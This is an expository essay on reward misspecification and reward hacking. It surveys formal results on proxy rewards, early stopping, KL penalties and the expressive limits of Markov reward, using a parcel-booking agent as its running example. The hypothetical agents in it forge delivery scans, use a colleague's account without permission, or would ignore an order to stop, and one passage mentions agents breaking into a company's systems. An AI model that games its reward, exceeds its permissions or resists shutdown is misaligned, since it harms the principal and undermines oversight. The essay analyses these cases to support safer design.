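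The distances are harder to interpret in large environments, where researchers have to estimate them from samples. Skalse and colleagues compared several reward functions for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. This time they did not halve the distance, so the maximum was 2. A function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have been at a distance of 0, but they estimated 0.90. Their other estimates were 1.26 for a function with a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might conclude that two equivalent reward functions were very different. Skalse and colleagues think this estimate was too high because the calculation makes all random errors positive, so they add up.

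### Knowing the environment

STARC distances apply to a particular environment, because redistribution depends on the probability of each result of an action. In the first section, a flat reward of 9.2 for the standard courier was equivalent to rewards of 10 for Friday and 6 for Monday, so the STARC distance between the two functions was 0. Suppose the courier's Friday rate falls from 80% to 20%. The rewards of 10 and 6 now average 6.8, less than the 7.2 for the economy service, so the principal would want the agent to switch. The flat reward is still 9.2, so the agent keeps booking the standard courier. With a reference policy that picks one of the three services at random, the distance between the functions is now 0.25, although neither function has changed.

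Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation. One needs to be able to sample what happens in the environment, which reinforcement learning requires anyway, but not to describe it completely. If the agent will work somewhere other than where it was trained, one can sample from the new environment instead. They also describe versions that don't depend on the environment but have weaker guarantees.

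This answer works if the new environment is available for testing. A designer who releases a parcel agent this year can't sample how couriers will perform next year, or which services they will introduce. She may then prefer EPIC, despite its weaker guarantee, or check the STARC distance under several plausible changes. She also needs the true reward function to compare with the learned one. Gleave and colleagues say the true function is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest comparing several learned functions with one another. If functions learned by different methods form a cluster, they are more likely to be right, though methods that share a mistaken assumption could agree on the wrong reward.

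## Whether near agreement is enough

A principal cannot tell from a high alignment score how much she stands to lose. In the parcel example, she loses 4 points with Agent 2 when the affordable Friday service has room, and 2 points with Agent 1 when it is full. If the service has room with probability q, her expected loss is 4q with Agent 2 and 2(1 − q) with Agent 1, and the two are equal when q is 1/3. If the service is full more than two thirds of the time, she should prefer Agent 2, although Agent 1's utilities are closer to her own.

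A disagreement does no harm until the agent can act on it. Suppose another agent shares the principal's utilities for all four outcomes, but there is a fifth outcome, e, in which it forges the delivery scan and dumps the parcel. She values e at −5 and the agent values it at 15. The agent serves her perfectly until it can forge scans. Then it chooses e every time, and she loses 15 points per parcel. More capable agents can reach more outcomes, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A ranking that is close enough for a weak agent may therefore not be close enough for a strong one.

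### Leaving out one thing the principal values

The best-known argument that small gaps can be ruinous concerns a proxy that omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that the principal values, such as fast delivery and money in the bank. The agent's proxy mentions only some of them. They prove that optimising such a proxy eventually pushes her utility below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

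- She always prefers more of each attribute, and her utility has no sudden jumps.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.
- The proxy rewards more of every attribute it mentions, ignores at least one, and never changes.
- The agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility.
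- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

For example, suppose the principal has 10 units of money. The agent spends s of them on speed and leaves m in savings. The principal's utility is −2^(−s) − 2^(−m), so each extra unit of either helps half as much as the one before. The proxy rewards only speed.

| Spent on speed (s) | Savings (m) | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 |
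| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the agent helps her, because she had too little speed. Then it makes her worse off, and by the last row it has borrowed 10 units in her name. If it could not borrow, savings would stop at 0 and the damage at −1, which is why the theorem needs the last assumption.

Among all the states that she would rate at −1 or better, consider one with the highest proxy score. From there the agent can still take a little more from savings and spend it on speed. This raises the proxy, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside the states she would accept. The argument works for any other cut-off and does not depend on how the agent searches.

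Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only two of these. Whichever two it covered, total utility ended up lower than at the start.

One remedy is to make the agent hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to protect things that nobody told it about, which is the aim of the side-effect penalties described earlier. The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. If the principal has 2 units of speed and 8 of savings, she most needs more speed, so a proxy for speed serves her well until both reach 5. She should then stop the agent or give it a new proxy. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and lets her change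 its objective. A wasteful agent could use up 100 units of savings for a tiny gain in speed and ruin her before she reacted.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A proxy reward can sometimes leave out something the owner values without causing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, but a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning both other rooms.

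"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its main theorem is that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

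The parcel example shows why random choices matter. Suppose a proxy assigns values of 10, 5, 5 and 0 to outcomes a, b, c and d. It ties b and c but reverses none of the principal's preferences among the four outcomes. A gamble with a 45% chance of outcome a and a 55% chance of outcome d is worth 4.5 under both functions. The principal values c at 4, so she prefers the gamble to getting c for certain. The proxy gives c a value of 5, so it ranks c above the gamble.

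The general reason is geometric. As with STARC, a reward function acts as a direction in the space of visit frequencies, or how often a policy makes each move. Policies of equal value lie on the same plane, at right angles to that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, their planes cross at an angle, and a change of policy into the wedge between them raises one value and lowers the other. The set of all policies fills a region with volume, so there is always room for such a change. The same is true of the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, so considering only those does not help.

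A hackable proxy is not always dangerous. With the proxy above, the worst switch that raises the proxy's score is from b to c with a tiny chance of a, which loses the principal just under 2 points. This fits the result that a small STARC distance limits the worst possible loss. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as strict, arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are excellent ones that it underrates. Their example is solving climate change, which an agent is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes.

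The prospects are better if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward then always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse them or tie them. The first is equivalent to the true reward, the second is hackable and the third is trivial, so no interesting unhackable proxy is left. The correction excludes only special cases like this one, and the paper calls the error a minor oversight.

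### Stopping early

These theorems prove that a bad switch exists, not that training will make it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often it does. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The researchers optimised proxies with increasing pressure in grids, trees and randomly generated environments, tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. That figure counts every fall, however small, so it measures how common the problem was in these artificial settings, not how serious.

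They explain the pattern with the same geometry. The visit frequencies that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, following the part of the proxy's direction that lies along it, and this may point away from the true reward. Further optimisation brings more such turns, and the true reward may start to fall after any of them.

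A designer who knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy can therefore stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a switch of policy is safe for every reward function within that angle as long as:

(gain in proxy value) / (distance between the policies' visit frequencies) ≥ sin θ × (size of the proxy)

Size here means the norm of the proxy without the parts that no policy can affect. Training should stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below this threshold.

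The parcel figures from the previous section show how cautious the rule is. Agent 1's utilities lie 23 degrees from the principal's and have a size of 7.21 after centring, so the threshold is 0.385 × 7.21 = 2.77. Switching from one certain outcome to another covers a distance of √2. A switch from b to c gains Agent 1 only 2 points, or 1.41 per unit of distance, which is below the threshold, so the rule blocks it. This is the only pair on which Agent 1 and the principal disagree. The rule allows the other five switches that Agent 1 favours.

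For Agent 2, at 46 degrees, the threshold rises to 5.20, and the only switch that passes is from a lost parcel to a Monday delivery. The rule blocks replacing a lost parcel with an affordable Friday delivery. The principal would welcome that switch, but it would not be an improvement under some other ranking within 46 degrees of Agent 2's.

In the experiments, early stopping always prevented the fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer underestimates the angle between the two, early stopping may not prevent the fall at all. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

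### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer often picks a proxy because it tracks what she wants in the situations she has seen. Average speed is a good guide to traffic flow when people drive normally. But in one simulation, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while cars trying to join it waited. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a trusted "base" policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimisation of the proxy that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

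Their main theorem guarantees a minimum improvement for a new policy that never does anything the base policy would never do:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ′ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the base policy's. A gain on the proxy counts only if it outweighs the penalty for this divergence, which is larger when the correlation is weaker.

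Suppose the base policy is a careless dispatcher whose parcels end in each of the four outcomes equally often, giving the principal an average score of 5. Under this policy, Agent 2's utilities have a correlation of 0.69 with hers. Always delivering on Monday raises Agent 2's score from 5 to 10. χ² is 3 because the agent produces outcome b four times as often as the dispatcher. The theorem guarantees the principal a gain of at least 0.7 points, and she gains 1. For Agent 1, with a correlation of 0.92, the guaranteed gain is at least 2.8 and the actual gain is 5.

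If the base policy is instead the standard courier, which delivers on Friday 80% of the time and on Monday otherwise, Agent 2's utilities have a correlation of −1 with hers. They no longer count as a proxy, and she has no guarantee. Whether two rankings nearly agree depends on the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better). The usual penalty limits changes in the agent's actions, while their penalty limits changes in how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. For language models the two limits are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence differs.

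| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty (KL, actions) | Their penalty (χ², visit frequencies) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
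| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every setting. The insulin simulation shows why limiting changes in actions is not enough. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent gave slightly less than normal at each dose, and over time the patient's glucose level moved far outside the healthy range.

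These results support the view that an imperfect proxy can be useful, with two reservations. First, the researchers used the true reward to identify the best penalty strength among those they tried, and a designer would not normally have the true reward. Second, staying near a mediocre policy can limit the benefit. In the pandemic setting, the penalty in the table recovered only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

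### Rare but extreme errors

The penalty commonly used to keep a language model close to its original version can also fail when the proxy's errors are rare but enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Training maximises the average of U minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no more true utility than the original model.

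For example, suppose the original model's error is at least t with probability 1/t², and a new policy makes errors above a million once in 10,000 answers. This adds at least 100 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002, and 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before. If such errors were exponentially rare instead, with probability e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100. In the first, heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, much larger than the KL divergence, although Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would not apply because the error has infinite variance.

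Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit if that utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language. The reward distributions were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous test, and a search for outputs with extreme scores found none that would make the trick worthwhile. However, they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice. They note that their theorem about heavy-tailed error shows only that bad policies exist, and that a bounded reward function prevents this failure.

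Low error on test data also offers limited protection, since an agent may seek out situations unlike the test cases. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to high regret. Penalizing an agent for departing from a reference policy does not generally remove the problem.

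The agent that forges delivery scans is a simple case. If forged scans make up one in a thousand test cases and the reward model overrates them by 20 points, its average error is only 0.02 points. An agent that can forge scans will still do so every time, and the principal will lose 15 points per parcel.

### Repairing the proxy

Because the agent exploits the proxy's mistakes, its behaviour also shows the designer where they are. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this to correct a proxy. They train an agent on the proxy and ask whether a history from this agent or one from a reference policy is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to add to the reward, train the agent again on the corrected reward, and repeat.

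Where the proxy agrees with the principal's answers, the method discourages changing it. Where it disagrees, the method lowers the reward of the worse history and leaves that of the better one alone, on the assumption that proxies usually go wrong by overrating something. Suppose a proxy gives 10 for any Friday delivery and 0 for a Monday one. When the principal says she prefers an affordable Monday delivery to an expensive Friday one, the method lowers the reward for the expensive Friday delivery, without having to learn from scratch that she wants the parcel to arrive.

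Experiments tested this in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato settings. In each, the repaired proxy produced a better policy than the reference policy and matched or beat every other method, usually with fewer comparisons. However, a program answered the comparisons using the known true reward, so the results do not show how well the method works with people.

Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic settings, but in the insulin setting performance eventually got worse. One would expect this if the corrections cover only mistakes that the agent has already found. A proxy that is good enough for a given amount of optimisation may need another repair before further training.

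### Is human value fragile?

The same disagreement arises when the stakes are much larger. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals that do not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except a dislike of boredom, which might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. He thought there was more than one value whose absence alone would ruin the future, though he did not claim this of every value.

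Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to this line of thought in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*. She argues that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell within that region, a future it controlled would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other human. She also doubts that systems that learn from examples will leave out whole components of value. Image generators trained on photographs learned to draw convincing faces without omitting features such as the nose.

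Yudkowsky's boredom example relies on most of the assumptions of the incomplete-proxy theorem. The mind in the example gives no weight to variety, nobody corrects it, and it can rearrange everything. Grace rejects the first of these assumptions because she expects learned values to be slightly wrong in many places instead of missing one thing entirely.

In the example with speed and savings, suppose the agent's utility is −2^(−s) − w·2^(−m), where w is the weight it gives to savings relative to the weight the principal gives them. With w = 1/16, the agent spends 7 units on speed and saves 3, and the principal's utility is −0.13, not much below the best possible −0.06. Even with w = 1/1,024, it neither saves nor borrows, and her utility is −1. Only when w is 0 does it keep borrowing until something stops it.

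This supports Grace's view as long as the agent also shares the principal's diminishing returns, so that each unit of savings it loses matters more to it than the last. An agent that valued every unit of speed at 1.01 and every unit of savings at 1 would be almost neutral between them, but would still borrow without limit to buy speed. Ordinary examples, in which neither speed nor savings is severely lacking, may not show which kind of agent training has produced.

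The comparison with faces has a similar weakness. An image generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. Its success is therefore better evidence about an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, than about one that optimises without limit. Grace partly answers this, because she also questions whether AI systems will be such determined optimisers, and notes that an agent has reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about the distant future.

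The existing theorems do not settle the matter for either side. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet rigorously shown that slight errors in a reward function could be catastrophic. The incomplete-proxy theorem does not show this either, because ignoring something that can fall without limit is not a slight error. But a guarantee that the principal will lose only a small share of what is at stake may not reassure her much. If outcomes range from 10 down to −1,000, losing 1% of that range means losing 10.1 points, which is more than the whole value of a parcel that arrives on Friday within budget.

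## Whether a reward function can express requirements about means

The measures and guarantees in the last two sections compare a proxy with the true reward function, so they assume that some reward function captures what the principal wants. A reward function can express simple requirements about means, for example through the penalty for using the colleague's account. It is less clear whether it can express requirements about how several steps fit together, how often the agent may break a rule, or what the agent must remain able to do. Moral philosophers similarly disagree about whether one can rewrite duties as rankings of outcomes.

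### Tasks that no reward function captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward function she uses to convey it. A task, in their account, can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all do better than every other policy
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
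- an ordering of histories of a fixed length, which may also have gaps

A Markov reward function depends only on the current step, so earlier events cannot affect the reward unless the state records them. Abel and colleagues consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. They prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

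Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, suppose the principal is sending two signed copies of a contract and wants them to go with different couriers, so that a strike at one courier cannot delay both. The agent books a courier for the first copy and then for the second, but the state at the second booking does not record which courier took the first copy. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for sending the first copy with courier 1 and courier 2, and let y₁ and y₂ be the corresponding rewards for the second copy.

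| First copy | Second copy | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier 1 | Courier 2 | Yes | x₁ + γ·y₂ |
| Courier 2 | Courier 1 | Yes | x₂ + γ·y₁ |
| Courier 1 | Courier 1 | No | x₁ + γ·y₁ |
| Courier 2 | Courier 2 | No | x₂ + γ·y₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ·(y₁ + y₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had a return of 10, the unacceptable ones would also average 10, so at least one of them would have a return of at least 10. This holds for any choice of the four rewards and any discount rate.

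In a shorter account with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position does not show that.

A small change to the task can make the requirement expressible. Suppose courier 1 is insured and the principal wants at least one copy to go with that courier. With rewards of 1 for courier 1 and 0 for courier 2, and γ = 0.9, the three acceptable policies have returns of 1.9, 1 and 0.9, and the unacceptable one has a return of 0. But if she also requires the three acceptable policies to be equally good, it follows from the sums in the table that the unacceptable one must be equally good too.

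The other counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose a principal wants an agent that would stop if someone told it to, but nobody ever does. This agent and an otherwise identical one that would ignore the order produce the same histories, so every reward function gives them the same return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such goals by assumption, because it treats goals as preferences over what happens. This is a limitation for designers who care about correctability, since a reward can favour the agent that would stop only if training includes orders to stop.

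### Finding the reward function when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function, or shows that none exists, for any task of the three kinds in any finite environment. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each step, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm searches for rewards that satisfy all these inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward function exists.

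The time needed to find a suitable reward function grows only moderately with the length of the task description, but that description may be very long. For example, an environment with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies to rank. The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

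"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" reports tests on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done, so this shows only that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived cases.

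In another of their experiments, a reward function conveyed how the agent should act. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without entering a fire, and it sometimes slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire made a safe sideways move and relied on a slip to make progress. With the reward function the algorithm designed, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

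### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states exactly which goals a Markov reward function can express. It defines a goal as a set of preferences over gambles on whole histories. These preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about time. Each condition excludes some goals that a principal might well have.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
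|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good | She cannot say whether reading a colleague's private messages is better or worse than losing a parcel |
| Transitivity | Her preferences do not go in circles | Three partners choose between services by majority vote |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option does not change which she prefers | The agent may use the account for at most one parcel in twenty |
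| Continuity | Some gamble on a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the one in between | The agent must not take even the smallest chance of using the account |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories never reverses her preference between them | The two copies of the contract must go with different couriers |

Doubts about completeness apply to values as well as to particular choices. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as examples of values that may not be comparable, but a designer who writes a reward function has to compare them.

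The partners' majority vote can be intransitive even if each partner's preferences are consistent. Suppose one partner ranks courier first, then rail, then van; another ranks rail, then van, then courier; and the third ranks van, then courier, then rail. Two partners prefer courier to rail, two prefer rail to van, and two prefer van to courier. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats circular preferences as incoherent, which is reasonable for one person but leaves a firm with no reward function when its votes are circular.

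The limit of one parcel in twenty breaks independence because it applies to an average. A courier booking has a return of 8.1 and a booking through the account has a return of 9. If the agent must do the same every time, the principal prefers the courier, since always using the account exceeds the limit. Now suppose that 95% of parcels will go by courier regardless and only the other 5% are undecided. Using the account for these stays within the limit and raises the average return from 8.1 to 8.145, so she prefers the account. Independence would require her to still prefer the courier, because both options include the same 95% of courier bookings.

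An absolute ban violates continuity. Suppose the principal prefers Friday by courier to Monday by courier, and prefers either to Friday through the account. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst options be exactly as good as Monday by courier. But any chance of using the account makes the mixture worse than Monday by courier, and a mixture with no such chance is Friday by courier, which is better.

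The fifth condition is new in the paper. If t is a step and A and B are two ways things might continue, it requires:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step, so an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it. In the contract example, the principal wants the second copy to go with whichever courier did not take the first. If she prefers one courier for the second booking considered on its own, one of the two possible first bookings has to reverse that preference. If she is indifferent, the condition would keep her indifferent whichever courier took the first copy.

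The five conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r for each step and a discount γ(t) such that:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history. The usual fixed discount rate is a special case.

### Recording the means in the state

A goal that breaks only the fifth condition can still be expressed by a more general kind of reward function. The designer can reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far, and these increases add up to the utility of the complete history. However, calculating them can require remembering the whole history. The standard fix is to add only the relevant facts about the past to the state.

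If every use of the colleague's account were wrong, the parcel agent's designer could penalise the login without keeping a record of it. But suppose using the account is acceptable as long as the colleague agrees before the parcel arrives. Nobody knows at the login whether he will agree, and on delivery the original state contains only the day and the cost. The designer therefore adds two facts to the state, whether the agent used the account and whether the colleague agreed. Outcome a, previously a single state with a reward of 10, becomes four states.

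| Account used | Colleague agreed | Reward for Friday within budget |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 7 |

The courier route still has a return of 8.1. Using the account has a return of 9 if the colleague agrees and 6.3 if he refuses, so an agent that expects him to refuse pays the courier. The reward still depends only on the current step, because the current state now contains the relevant part of the past. The same change works for the contract, where the state must record which courier took the first copy.

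Recording past events in the state increases the number of states. Each yes-or-no fact can double it, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. Recording the full history adds far more, since twenty steps with three choices each produce nearly 3.5 billion histories. An agent that learns about each state separately needs experience of every copy of the original states. A neural network can transfer what it learns from one copy to another, but then it has to learn that the record sometimes matters. The designer also has to know in advance which facts to record, and needs a record that the agent cannot falsify.

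Reward machines keep this extra memory small. A reward machine has a few internal states, such as "account not used" and "account used", and moves between them as events occur. The agent's reward for each step depends on both the machine's state and the environment's. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares reward machines with other methods.

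Adding memory does not help with the other four conditions. Even if every complete history has its own number, the agent still averages those numbers over the histories that might occur, and a goal that breaks independence or continuity cannot be expressed as such an average.

### A price and a prohibition

The difference matters most for rules that a principal regards as absolute. A penalty only reduces the reward for breaking a rule, so the agent still breaks it when the gain is larger than the penalty, as it did for the urgent parcel described earlier. For an ordinary parcel, if the designer subtracts p points for logging in to the account, using the account is worth 9 − p points and using the courier is worth 8.1, so the agent obeys the rule when p is above 0.9.

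In a known, finite environment where the agent always has a permitted alternative, a large enough penalty for breaking a rule ensures that the best policy never breaks it. There are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, and each one that ever breaks the rule does so with some fixed, nonzero probability, so one penalty can be large enough to outweigh what any of them gains.

A finite penalty is still not a prohibition, because the agent will accept a small enough risk of incurring it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it lacks permission to use the account. The expected penalty is then p/100, so the agent pays the courier only if p is above 90. If the chance is one in 10,000, p has to be above 9,000. No finite p is large enough for every possible risk, whereas a principal with an absolute ban would prefer the courier however small the risk.

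Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward function can order all policies according to a lexicographic goal, in which one aim has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as two aims that always agree. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to match the whole ordering, not just the best policy, because training rarely finds the best policy.

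When the limit is above zero, a penalty p for each use of the account can fail to single out even the best policy. The agent would use the account for exactly one parcel in twenty, chosen at random, only if it were indifferent between the account and the courier. It always uses the account if p is below 0.9 and never does if p is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, every mixture is equally good, including using the account every time. Skalse and Abate give the similar example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no reward function can make the only best policy. Constrained training can aim at such a limit because it tracks use of the account separately from the reward.

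A principal may nevertheless be better off with a finite penalty than a ban. If the parcel contains medicine that someone needs tonight, she may want the agent to use the account. A ban on every risk could also stop the agent from doing anything, since almost any booking has a tiny chance of being unauthorised. If she banned only risks above 1%, two bookings with a risk of 0.8% each would be allowed separately but forbidden together, because their combined risk is about 1.6%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute moral duties in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).

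### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate prove that when a principal has several aims, each with its own reward function, a single reward function can express their combination only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes some ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose two customers need the last Friday slot, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it and nothing to the other. A principal who cares most about the worse-off customer's expected result prefers to toss a coin, which gives each customer an expected 5. Any reward function values the coin toss at the average of the two possible outcomes, so it cannot rank the toss above both of them.

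Skalse and Abate also consider attitudes to risk. For a single parcel, the designer can make the agent as cautious as she likes by changing the rewards for the four outcomes. Over many parcels she has less freedom. Suppose she prefers five punctual deliveries a month for certain to an even chance of eleven or none. A reward of 1 per punctual delivery favours the gamble, which averages 5.5. They prove that if two reward functions rank every conceivable history in the same order, and the discount rate is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. She therefore cannot keep her ranking of histories and change only the attitude to risk. She can get around this by including the number of punctual deliveries so far in the state and making each one earn less than the last.

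Their third group of goals, which they call modal after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary, concerns what the agent could do. For example, the principal may want the agent always to be able to recall the parcel, whether or not it ever does. If she knows that only courier 1 accepts recalls, she can penalise booking courier 2. But if the couriers swap terms, the same penalty pushes the agent towards the courier that doesn't accept recalls. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal goal has a suitable reward function in each environment, but that no single reward function works in all of them unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

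The side-effect penalties described earlier belong to this group, because they compare what the agent could still reach or achieve. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method in which the agent learns how well it could do at a side task, such as recalling the parcel, and its reward depends on that estimate. They did not build or test it. Specialised algorithms already exist for some goals in all three groups, so these theorems limit what a standard reward function can express, not what an agent can learn.

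### Other ways to state a goal

No practical alternative to a reward function is better in every respect. Subramani and colleagues compared every pair of 17 ways of stating an objective to see whether one can express all the orderings of policies that the other can. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but many of the other methods can each express something that competing methods cannot.

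Linear temporal logic, for example, is a language for statements about histories that use words such as "always" and "eventually". A policy's score is the probability that the statement comes true. Suppose the statement is "the agent never uses the account", and the agent sends parcels indefinitely. If it has a 0.1% chance of using the account for each parcel, it will almost certainly use it eventually, so its policy scores 0. A policy of never using the account scores 1. Discounted rewards, even from a reward machine, cannot reproduce this jump, because a small enough change in the policy always makes only a small change in its value. Linear temporal logic can therefore express a prohibition that discounted rewards cannot.

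But a statement in the logic is either true or false of a history. In an environment without chance, the logic can't strictly rank three deterministic policies, so it can't express that delivering a parcel on Friday is better than delivering it on Monday, which is better than losing it.

Assigning a number to every complete history is more flexible, but Subramani and colleagues show that it still cannot express the goal of reaching a threshold, such as a 50% chance of a particular history, with no preference for exceeding it. Some lexicographic orderings cannot be represented by numbers at all. The most expressive methods they compare list the ordering of policies directly, and they suspect that nobody can optimise these in general. Their comparison shows which goals a designer gives up with each method, but it does not establish which method to use because they did not study how hard each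 one is to optimise.

### Duties as rankings of outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about and who chose it. This distinction closely resembles the repair of the parcel agent's state. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would gladly sit in the most comfortable chair if the host led him to it, but would not hurry over to claim it. The culmination outcome is the same either way. Likewise, the two ways of getting a parcel delivered on Friday within budget have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, so a principal who cares about permission can rank them differently.

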